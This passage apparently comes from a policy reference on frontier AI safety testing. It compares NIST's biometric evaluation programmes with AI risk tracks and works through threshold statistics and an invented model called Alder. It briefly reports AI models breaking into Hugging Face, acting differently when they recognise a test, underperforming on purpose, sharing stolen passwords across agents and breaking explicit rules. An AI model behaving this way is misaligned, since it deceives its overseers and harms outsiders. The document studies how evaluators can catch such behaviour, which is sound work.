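A false match rate of one in a million applies to comparisons between strangers, but an algorithm in use may also have to compare relatives. Algorithms often match identical twins to each other, and they can match other siblings too. Twins and other multiple births made up about 3% of American births in 2022. An impostor can also wear a disguise or look for a victim who resembles them. NIST therefore runs separate tests on twins, morphed photos and attempts to fool the camera.

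Operational tests, the third kind, measure a system in real use and so avoid most of these problems. Their drawback is that nobody knows which users are impostors. An airport can count the genuine travellers its gates turn away, because those people go to a desk and prove who they are, but it may never find out about an impostor who gets through.

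## How mature the frontier AI tracks are by the NIST programmes' measures

NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996 and face recognition since 2000, whereas governments began testing frontier AI models only in 2023. In its request for public comments on its draft guide to benchmark testing, CAISI wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Some weaknesses of the frontier tests therefore exist because the tests are new, and testers could fix these by copying NIST's biometric programmes, but copying won't fix the weaknesses that come from the nature of the models.

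### Seven measures of maturity

The checklist below, compiled for this report, lists the features that make biometric results useful to people who took no part in the tests.

- **Published plan:** the rules, scoring and dates are public before testing starts.
- **Sequestered data:** developers can't see the test data in advance.
- **Stable measure:** results from different years are comparable and come with a stated uncertainty.
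- **Repeated rounds:** the tester runs the same kind of test on each new generation of products.
- **Named results:** readers can see which product got which score.
- **Open participation:** any developer that accepts the rules can enter.
- **User's pass mark:** whoever will rely on the product decides which score is good enough.

Even the biometric programmes don't have all seven. For example, the speaker evaluation leaves team names out of its report.

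The marks in the table are also this reference's own assessment, and cover only what institutes and outside testers have made public.

| Measure | Cyber | Chemical and biological | Autonomy | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | Partly: CAISI fixes its tests in advance but has no public schedule | No: UK AISI promised laboratory results without a date | No: UK AISI has announced no further report | Partly: UK AISI publishes its principles but no schedule |
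| Sequestered data | Partly: the institutes mix public and private tests | Yes: UK AISI keeps its question sets private | Partly: UK AISI has published two benchmarks but withholds high-risk tasks | Yes: CAISI keeps its misuse requests private |
| Stable measure | Partly: error bars are common, but leading models have outgrown the longest tasks | Partly: scores show a trend, but models now beat the expert baseline | No: METR's estimates for one model ran from 11 to over 270 hours | No: the hours needed to find a jailbreak depend on the attacker's tools |
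| Repeated rounds | Yes: successive models attempt The Last Ones | Yes: UK AISI has compared several generations of models | Partly: UK AISI's latest scores stop at models from October 2025 | Yes: CAISI tests successive Chinese models |
| Named results | Yes: UK AISI names American and Chinese models | No: UK AISI mostly reports trends | Partly: METR names models, but UK AISI mostly doesn't | Partly: CAISI names models, but UK AISI mostly doesn't |
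| Open participation | No: early access to closed models needs an agreement | No: UK AISI chooses which systems to test | No: METR depends on developers for early access | No: the institutes choose the models |
| User's pass mark | No: OpenAI decides whether its own model is Critical | No: Anthropic decides whether its own model reaches CB-1 | No: the field has no agreed measure of self-improvement | No: developers judge their own protections |

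Cyber is the most mature track and autonomy the least. But cyber's maturity rating could fall because the American testing framework is still secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to release key documents about it. They had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the freedom of information law.

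Testers could most easily improve how they state uncertainty, since that takes better statistics and few new tests. Jamison (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST thinks common benchmark practice often falls short in this area.

Setting the pass mark is harder. An airport has a reason to choose the threshold for a face-recognition gate carefully, because it has to deal with the queues and impostors if the gate is bad. The buyer of an AI model has less reason to, since other people would suffer most of the harm from its misuse. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, finds that five large developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Outsiders can't check whether a model passed if the framework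 sets no numerical threshold.

According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security non-profit FAR.AI ranks named models by how well they resist the same set of attacks, and has published a minimum standard for safeguards that it thinks every frontier model should meet. The tester wrote this standard, so it isn't quite a user's pass mark, but a customer or regulator could adopt it.

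### What does not carry over

When NIST tests face recognition, it already knows whether two photos show the same person. Some frontier AI tests also have a known answer, such as whether a model found the hidden text on a server. But governments want to know whether the model would enable a serious attack, and there is no known answer to check that against. They use test scores as a substitute, and only human trials and real incidents can show how good a substitute the scores are.

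A face algorithm also arrives finished, because its developer has already tuned it. Frontier testers have to do the elicitation themselves, which uses up test tasks. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a starting point that testers tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks and report the score on the rest. If a model solves half of an institute's 100 tasks, a score based on all 100 has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, but a score based on only 25 has a margin of about 20. Testers with thousands of questions would still have enough left for a precise score, and the International Network says they can tune on a smaller share. But The Last Ones is a single computer network, so testers can't split it this way.

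The product being tested is also less fixed. The network warns that the same model can have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it. CAISI explains in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that it tested a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong.

Keeping test data from the developer is harder when the model is closed. NIST runs face algorithms on its own computers, and CAISI can do the same with open-weight models. But CAISI reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so its test questions went to computers it didn't control. Even the two "yes" marks for sequestered data are therefore weaker than they would be in the face tests. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to test models while keeping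 data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

Face recognition software doesn't try to cheat either, as the OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Frontier models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even a perfectly repeatable result could be a poor guide to ordinary use.

Frontier tests also become outdated much faster. By late July 2026, about three months after the first model completed The Last Ones, UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had done so, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model they reported completing it. CAISI partly addresses this by keeping old results in the statistical model behind its capability scale. For example, it still includes results from Cybench and CVE-Bench, two cyber benchmarks that it used in an evaluation including an earlier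 Kimi model and has since replaced with newer ones. If enough models have taken both old and new tests, their scores show how much harder the new tasks are, and the series can continue. The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, which may be wrong for a model that is good at puzzles but poor at long attacks.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies much of the biometric approach to AI models in general. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE, not CAISSI. In a road map dated 24 July, NIST (2026) describes a "sequestered testbed" in which it tests models on data their developers haven't seen.

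Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers give NIST an original dataset that others can't access and a meaningful task to perform on it. Model providers submit models. A hospital, for example, could learn how well leading models read its scans without giving the scans to an AI company. The companies would learn how their models compared with others on the same task. NIST treats the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

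The programme has four phases:

1. NIST accepts a very limited number of further tests and models, to practise working with outside partners.
2. It accepts a small number, with more variety in the tasks and methods.
3. It accepts a large number and concentrates on scaling up.
4. The programme keeps growing and adapts to new needs.

NIST gives no dates for these phases, because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. It eventually wants hundreds of automated tests. A leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with their uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* also promises summary reports at least once a year.

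The first three tasks are in image analysis. One uses measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. The table shows the results NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed in mid-August 2026. A score of 0 would be perfect in each case.

| Task | Trials | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether an image shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
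| Check whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Tell whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

All three results come from "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST doesn't otherwise identify. On the genetics task, it did worse than a program that always gives the same answer, which would have an average error rate of 0.5 because it would get every case of one kind wrong and every case of the other kind right. The task was therefore too hard for at least one model, but an anonymous score is of little use to a laboratory choosing a model.

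On paper, AITE has most of the features on the checklist, including open participation, which the frontier tracks lack. But it has no tests of dangerous capabilities, and adding them would be difficult. Its tasks take text and images and return text, whereas a cyber range needs an agent that can act on a network. NIST also plans to secure AITE for sensitive but unclassified data, so it couldn't take over the classified cyber benchmarks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against assuming that a model will do equally well on new data or tasks. That warning matters more for AITE than for the frontier tracks because AITE has only three tests.

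### STREAM, a standard for reporting

Companies can make their results easier to judge without joining a common test. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist for the documents that developers publish with their models. Its first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups: threat, test construction, elicitation, results, comparison baseline and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

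One criterion covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the tester decided this beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues describe a laboratory troubleshooting test on which novices score 60%. The tester registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, while a higher score would be only weak evidence of it and would require more testing. Registering this threshold stops a company from reinterpreting a score after seeing it, although the threshold isn't a user's pass mark.

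STREAM also lets a company leave hazardous details out of its report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body adds a statement to the report. Outsiders still can't check those details themselves, but they no longer have to rely only on the company's word.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one company had provided some of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would disprove the conclusions. Gemini's report fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test.

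These omissions can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The equal scores suggest no progress from o1 to o3, but the easier version may have been too easy to separate them.

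All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they admit that scoring the reports took some subjective judgement. They invited the companies to dispute the scores. The reports predate the standard, so the low marks don't show that companies ignored it.

A more basic limit is that the standard assesses only the reporting of a test, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed one. The standard also doesn't cover human trials or expert attacks on safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to cyber and AI self-improvement, where readers need detail just as much.

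### Whether frontier tests should follow the NIST model

The argument for following NIST is that developers' own results are hard to compare and tend to overstate their models' abilities. DeepSeek's tests put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On CAISI's private PortBench, the gap was much wider, with scores of 44% and 60%.

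Training on public test questions could explain this, but so could DeepSeek's choice of tests, since V4 Pro was also well behind on a public set of hacking tasks. Either way, a customer who relied on DeepSeek's report would have overrated the model. CAISI also has a bias to guard against, because it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. It committed to its tests in advance, so at least it couldn't choose them after seeing where DeepSeek did badly.

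A private test is useful for the same reason. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with the American institute, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in this claim, but the PortBench result is consistent with it.

The argument against a rigid programme is that it would keep measuring the wrong thing. UK AISI's token limit, for example, kept its cyber scores comparable but increasingly hid what new models could do. Open participation could also waste scarce staff time. AITE tests models in the order they arrive, which is fair to developers, but an institute with a few weeks to examine the most capable model yet can't leave it queued behind weaker ones. And a public leaderboard for biology could show malicious users which model to try.

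These are good reasons to reject open participation and to withhold names in biology, but much weaker reasons to reject the rest of the checklist. The International Network recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but allows different prompts and settings for each model when the aim is to find out what it can do. An institute could therefore publish its scoring rules and its method for calculating uncertainty before a test, then choose the prompts and settings that suit each model and report them. This would not reveal any dangerous tasks, and it would make it harder for an institute or a company to change the standard after seeing the score.

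## How to organise a portfolio across tracks

An institute that tests one model in several tracks has to make one recommendation about the release from results in units that can't be added together, such as percentages of tasks solved, expert hours and odds ratios. Published proposals cover parts of this job, mainly how to choose tests and when to repeat them. The coverage map and the rules for combining results are this reference's own reasoning, and the figures in the examples are invented unless the text names a source.

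### From a harm to a coverage map

Planning should start from the harm, not from the tests an institute already has. CSIS pictures a harmful outcome as a gate, and an actor's skills and resources as a ladder that reaches partway up it. A model can add rungs, but actors start at different heights. In August 2026, for instance, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 working viruses. This adds a rung for a well-equipped laboratory but does little for a novice, who cannot make or screen the designs. A single "biology" entry would merge the risks from these two kinds of actor.

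For each pathway, testers should write down the harm, the actor and what that actor already has. CSIS also wants them to record which bottleneck the model weakens, what obstacles remain, whether the same ability helps defenders, and how much faster, larger, more reliable or better hidden the attack becomes.

Testers then split the pathway into steps. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five steps: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Testers assign each step to a track and choose the kind of evidence that suits it. The table does this for three pathways, using only public evidence.

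| Actor and step | Track | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals turn a software flaw into an exploit | Cyber | Automated tasks on real flaws | Little |
| Criminals cross a company's network | Cyber | Cyber ranges | Networks with people defending them |
| Criminals get past the model's refusals | Safeguards | Timed attacks by experts | Results for most named models |
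| A novice plans how to recreate a known virus | Chemical and biological | Question sets; a trial of written instructions | Success rates for each group in the trial |
| The novice does the laboratory work | Chemical and biological | One eight-week trial | A comparable trial with 2026 models |
| A model copies itself to other machines | Autonomy | Tests of separate steps | The whole sequence; scores for 2026 models |
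| A model attacks outsiders unprompted | Propensity | Simulations and incidents | Rates in ordinary use |
| Many agents share what they learn | Autonomy and propensity | The Hugging Face breach | A regular test |

The last column lists the empty cells. An institute can't fill them all, so it should start with the step that still stops the actor. If novices can already get good written instructions but fail in the laboratory, another set of written questions will hardly change the estimate of risk, while a new laboratory trial could change it a lot. Every step still needs at least a small test, because experts can pick the wrong bottleneck, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. An attacker might also use one model for ideas and another for practical details to get past a step that each model fails alone.

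Popular benchmarks fit this purpose badly. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. They found 31 questions on offensive cyber, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and five on autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade oversight, replicate itself or do AI research.

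These were general benchmarks, so such things may still be tested elsewhere. Counting questions is also a weak way to measure coverage. Harmful manipulation came out as 88.2% covered, mainly because the researchers counted ordinary factual questions as tests of a model's tendency to make things up. Eight expert hacking tasks are better evidence about cyber risk than thousands of such questions are about manipulation. A useful map records the quality and age of the evidence for each step.

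Governments' rules have a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found human uplift testing only twice in its sample.

### Why the worst track should decide

Averaging scores across tracks, the simplest way to combine them, can hide a serious danger in one track. Suppose testers rate danger from 0 to 100 and want to restrict access at 70. One model scores 95 in cyber and 15 in each of three other tracks, for an average of 35. Another scores 40 in all four. Both averages are below 70, and the second model looks more dangerous, although only the first can bring down a hospital's network.

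Weighting the tracks unequally doesn't help. For the first model to reach 70, cyber would need about 69% of the total weight, leaving about 10% for each of the other three tracks. A model that scored 95 in biology and 15 elsewhere would then get only 23.

European water regulators have a similar problem, because a river full of healthy plants may have no fish. Under the EU's "one-out, all-out" rule, the worst biological result decides the river's class. Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, reports that British specialists thought this rule suited measures of different pressures on a river, while pooling the evidence suited measures of the same pressure. *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) tested the rule on simulated and real data. The rule gave acceptable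 results when the measures reflected different pressures and weren't too uncertain, but adding measures of the same pressure was especially problematic.

The same division makes sense for AI. Biology and cyber are different dangers, so a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in the other. The track with the most serious consequence should decide the outcome. But three tests of hacking skill concern the same danger, so testers should pool their results.

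The drawback of letting any track stop a release is false alarms. If each of four tracks wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent, the share of safe models that get at least one flag is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

A developer that has nearly one in five safe models held back will soon find reasons to ignore the tests. Adding propensity as a fifth track raises the share to 22.6%.

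Statisticians can correct for this by raising the alarm threshold on each track. With four tracks, the Bonferroni correction that Ellis mentions would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.25% per track and the combined rate to about 4.9%. But a test that raises fewer alarms also misses dangerous models more often. If scores follow a bell curve and the test originally missed 20% of dangerous models, it would now miss about 40%.

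It is better for an alarm to trigger a deeper test and a short hold than a final decision. If the deeper test also has a 5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the screen's, only about 1% of safe models would fail both tests in at least one of the four tracks. This approach also misses some dangerous models, but fewer. If the screen catches 80% of dangerous models and the deeper test confirms 95% of those, the two together catch 76%.

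### Why three clean tests can be worth little more than one

Within a track, testers usually want several tests to agree before they clear a model. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, all three tests will miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of dangerous models.

The misses are unlikely to be independent. The same team often runs all three tests with the same software, and if that software is poor, the model will look weak on everything. Let s be the chance of a shared fault that defeats all the tests, and q the chance that a single test misses for reasons of its own. Then:

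joint miss rate = s + (1 − s) × q³

If s is 10% and each test still misses 20% overall, q is about 11% and the joint miss rate is 10.1%, more than 12 times the 0.8% expected if the tests failed independently. With only two tests it would be 11.1%, so the third test lowers the joint miss rate by only one percentage point. Halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it by about five. An institute should therefore pay a second team to elicit the model's capabilities with that team's own tools before it pays for a fourth test.

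Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied this more formally. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby) uses different calculations depending on how independent the supporting claims are. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a plausible example in which a second, different kind of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third. It also shows that a second piece of evidence that fully supports a claim can sometimes reduce confidence in it. Something similar could happen in AI testing. If a new model fails even the easy tasks that its predecessor solved, the low score seems reassuring, but it is also a sign that the test is broken or the model is underperforming on purpose.

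### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

An institute can mistakenly clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. In speaker recognition, NIST uses a detection cost that weighs two such errors by how often they happen and how serious they are. Testers can use the same measure to choose an alarm level.

Suppose 5% of the models that reach a test are dangerous. With the alarm at a score of 70, the test misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones. With the alarm at 60, it misses 5% and flags 25%. If clearing a dangerous model costs 50 times as much as holding a safe one, the costs are:

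alarm at 70: 50 × 0.20 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.55

alarm at 60: 50 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.36

The lower alarm is better, even though it flags five times as many safe models. It stays better as long as clearing a dangerous model does more than about 25 times as much harm as holding a safe one. People who can't agree on the exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above 25.

The same reasoning applies after the tests. If clearing a dangerous model is r times as bad as holding a safe one, the institute should hold a model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r at 50, that is about 2%. The threshold should differ between the steps of the release-gate scale. A small chance of danger can justify safeguards but not a stop, because an unnecessary filter harms a developer much less than an unnecessary cancellation.

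This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Ellis distinguishes a "fail-safe" stance, in which quality must be somewhat better than the standard to pass, from "benefit of the doubt", in which it can be somewhat worse. The British water specialists preferred to give the benefit of the doubt, and most assessments required 95% confidence before failing a river. A river that was 90% likely to be in poor condition would therefore pass. That is defensible when the regulator can take more samples next month, but not when a model's weights can't be recalled or the model could help someone start an epidemic.

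### Spending effort where it could change the decision

The Frontier Model Forum describes three levels of testing that an institute can use in sequence. The cheapest level compares a new model with an earlier one the developer already considers acceptable, mostly on automated benchmarks. The next tests the specific skills that experts see as bottlenecks. The most expensive simulates a large part of an attack, sometimes with human participants. The forum says developers may err on the side of sending too many models to the next level, since missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test.

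METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, turns this into a simple rule. A model can skip the full evaluation only if it scores below a limit on general benchmarks, scores well below human experts on inexpensive tests of dangerous skills, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. The template bases its limits on models from early 2024, so every current frontier model would need the full evaluation. A leading developer could keep the structure but base the limits on its last fully evaluated model.

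The tracks don't all need testing at the same time. Tests for misuse by low-skilled criminals can wait until shortly before release, because these criminals can misuse a model only once it is widely available. Autonomy and deception may cause trouble inside the company during training, and the forum suggests that they may need earlier attention, a view the Hugging Face breach supports.

Testers can also save computing by stopping evaluations early. UK AISI's tool, optstop, can end a single task or a group of tasks once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved between 57% and 97% of planned trials in every setting the institute tried. The accompanying paper, Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, used 200 items with ten repeats each, so a full run of 2,000 trials shrank to between 60 and 860. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*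 (Arviv, 2026) describes a separate method that cut computing by 80% on a leaderboard of image-and-text models, if testers accept a slightly wider margin of error.

These savings come from public benchmarks with many short questions. Stopping early saves little on a cyber range with ten planned runs, and AISI says that leaner designs will save less. It could also miss rare successes, and a single one may be what the test is meant to find, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The tool doesn't measure the quality of elicitation either, so it may stop early with a very precise estimate of how a badly equipped model performs. The saved money is therefore best spent on longer runs and better tools for the hardest tasks.

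### When to test again

A result applies to one model, with certain tools, at one time. CSIS recommends reassessment after any material change in performance. METR's template calls for a full evaluation whenever a developer uses four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) as it used for the last model it fully evaluated, and at least every six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so the six-month rule would now matter mostly for models that stay on sale unchanged.

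A sensible list of triggers would be:

- The developer passes METR's fourfold limit, or six months go by.
- The model gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer. The Frontier Model Forum thinks this may need its own assessment even if benchmark scores don't rise.
- Someone publishes a better way to elicit such models, or a new jailbreak.
- The developer widens access, connects the model to new tools or weakens a safeguard.
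- The model, or a close relative, is involved in a serious incident.

The last three are this reference's additions to the published proposals. Only the affected tracks need a retest. For example, a new jailbreak is a reason to repeat the safeguards tests but not the biology tests, because it doesn't make the model better at biology.

### Dividing the tracks among institutes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier safety evaluation. It would be wasteful for every institute to build its own cyber range and write its own virology questions, so one institute could lead each track and share its tasks with the others.

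Complete specialisation would be a mistake, because duplication is the best protection against shared faults. If each of two teams has a 10% chance of eliciting a model's capabilities badly, and for unrelated reasons, the chance that both do is 1%. The benefit shrinks if they use the same software or get the same restricted version of the model. A second institute should therefore bring its own people and tools, and repeat only the tests whose results could change a release.

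Duplication also protects against political decisions like the American halt in publication and the reported gap in British access to new models. Any track that depended on one institute could have suddenly lost its public results.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluations built by governments, government contractors, outside groups with grants, and AI companies. Because the companies have a conflict of interest, a reasonable split would let them run the screening tests that need few resources, with an institute checking a sample, and leave the decisive tests to outsiders.

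### One invented model, from screen to recommendation

Suppose a company has trained a model called Alder with five times the effective compute of its predecessor. That exceeds METR's fourfold limit, so an institute runs a full evaluation over four weeks. The institute writes down its triggers before the model arrives.

| Track | First result | Trigger | Deeper test | Recommended step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
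| Cyber | 82% of short tasks | 70% | Completes a range in 14 of 40 runs; a second team gets 16 of 40 | Restricts access |
| Chemical and biological | No alarm on three tests | More than a 2% chance of danger | A second team repeats the tests; no alarm | Requires safeguards |
| Autonomy | 41% of long tasks; predecessor got 44% | Above 75%, or below the predecessor | Testers find a broken tool; 58% after the repair | Informs |
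| Safeguards | Jailbreak takes 9 hours for biology, 40 minutes for cyber | Under 5 hours | 8 hours for cyber after the company's repairs | Requires safeguards |
| Propensity | 3 serious violations of explicit rules in 500 runs | Any serious violation | Staff read the records; all three are genuine | Restricts access |

The cyber result is easy to interpret. Both teams found that Alder could complete the attack in more than a third of runs, so luck can't explain the result and the teams didn't miss much capability through poor elicitation.

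Biology needs more thought. The institute must judge whether Alder is too capable for the safeguards that the company built for its predecessor. Before testing, the institute's experts put the chance of that at 20%, because of the jump in compute. Each of the three tests misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If their misses were independent, three clean results would reduce the chance of danger to about 0.2%, well under the 2% threshold. With a 10% chance of a shared fault, it would still be 2.9%, which is above the threshold. So the institute can't yet clear the model, although no test has flagged it.

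It brings in a second team with different software. When that team also finds nothing, the experts lower their estimate of the chance of a shared fault to 3%, and the estimated chance of danger falls to 0.9%. Alder can therefore keep its predecessor's biological safeguards.

In autonomy, the model scored lower than its predecessor despite having five times the compute, which was a warning sign. The Frontier Model Forum notes that unexpectedly low scores may indicate a faulty set-up or deliberate underperformance, and in this case the cause was a broken tool.

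The violations are rare, but each one broke an explicit rule. The 95% interval for their true rate runs from 0.2% to 1.7%. The company retrains the model and offers to repeat the 500 runs. Even zero violations in those runs would only show that the rate was below about 0.6%, which is the rate measured before retraining. So the institute asks for 2,000 runs in new situations, which could lower that limit to 0.15%.

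It recommends releasing Alder to the public with the biological safeguards and the repaired cyber filters, and giving full hacking help only to vetted security teams. It also recommends that nobody outside the company run Alder as an unattended agent until the model passes the longer propensity test. The report lists what the institute didn't test, including novices in a laboratory, networks with human defenders and large groups of agents. The company could ignore the recommendations under current rules in the United States and Britain.

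### Three objections

Critics could fairly call this false precision. Nobody has measured the 20% starting estimate for Alder or the 10% chance of a shared fault, and the Frontier Model Forum says the field has no agreed way to turn test results into estimates of real-world risk. But experts who decide without numbers make the same guesses, and outsiders can't see them. Because an official could quote "0.9%" as if somebody had measured it, an institute should publish the point at which its advice would change, so that readers can debate it. For Alder, the biological advice would change if clearing a dangerous model were more than about 110 times as bad as holding a safe one.

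A coverage map also can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. Before July 2026, few maps would have had a row for 1,200 agents sharing stolen passwords. The institute should keep some staff time, perhaps 15%, for open-ended attacks on the model and for reading records without a particular question in mind. It should also add a row to the map after every surprising incident. These steps will still miss some dangers, which is a reason to release models in stages.

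Developer influence is the hardest problem. In the twenty-jurisdiction survey, 90 of 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment, and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Developers also decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. That would stop a company from picking a friendly tester, but the company could still give the tester only a week and a restricted version of the model.

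*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a common vocabulary for evaluators' access. Its three levels run from AL1, where evaluators can only send prompts and get minimal information, to AL3, where they can examine the model's internals and get comprehensive information. An institute could print the level beside every result and let it affect the decision. If Alder's testers had only had AL1 access, and that limit had caused all their misses, three clean biology tests would provide hardly more evidence than one. The chance of danger would be about 5.5%, too high for the institute to clear the model. A company that wanted a clean report would then have a reason to give evaluators more access, provided the report mattered to its customers or its regulator.
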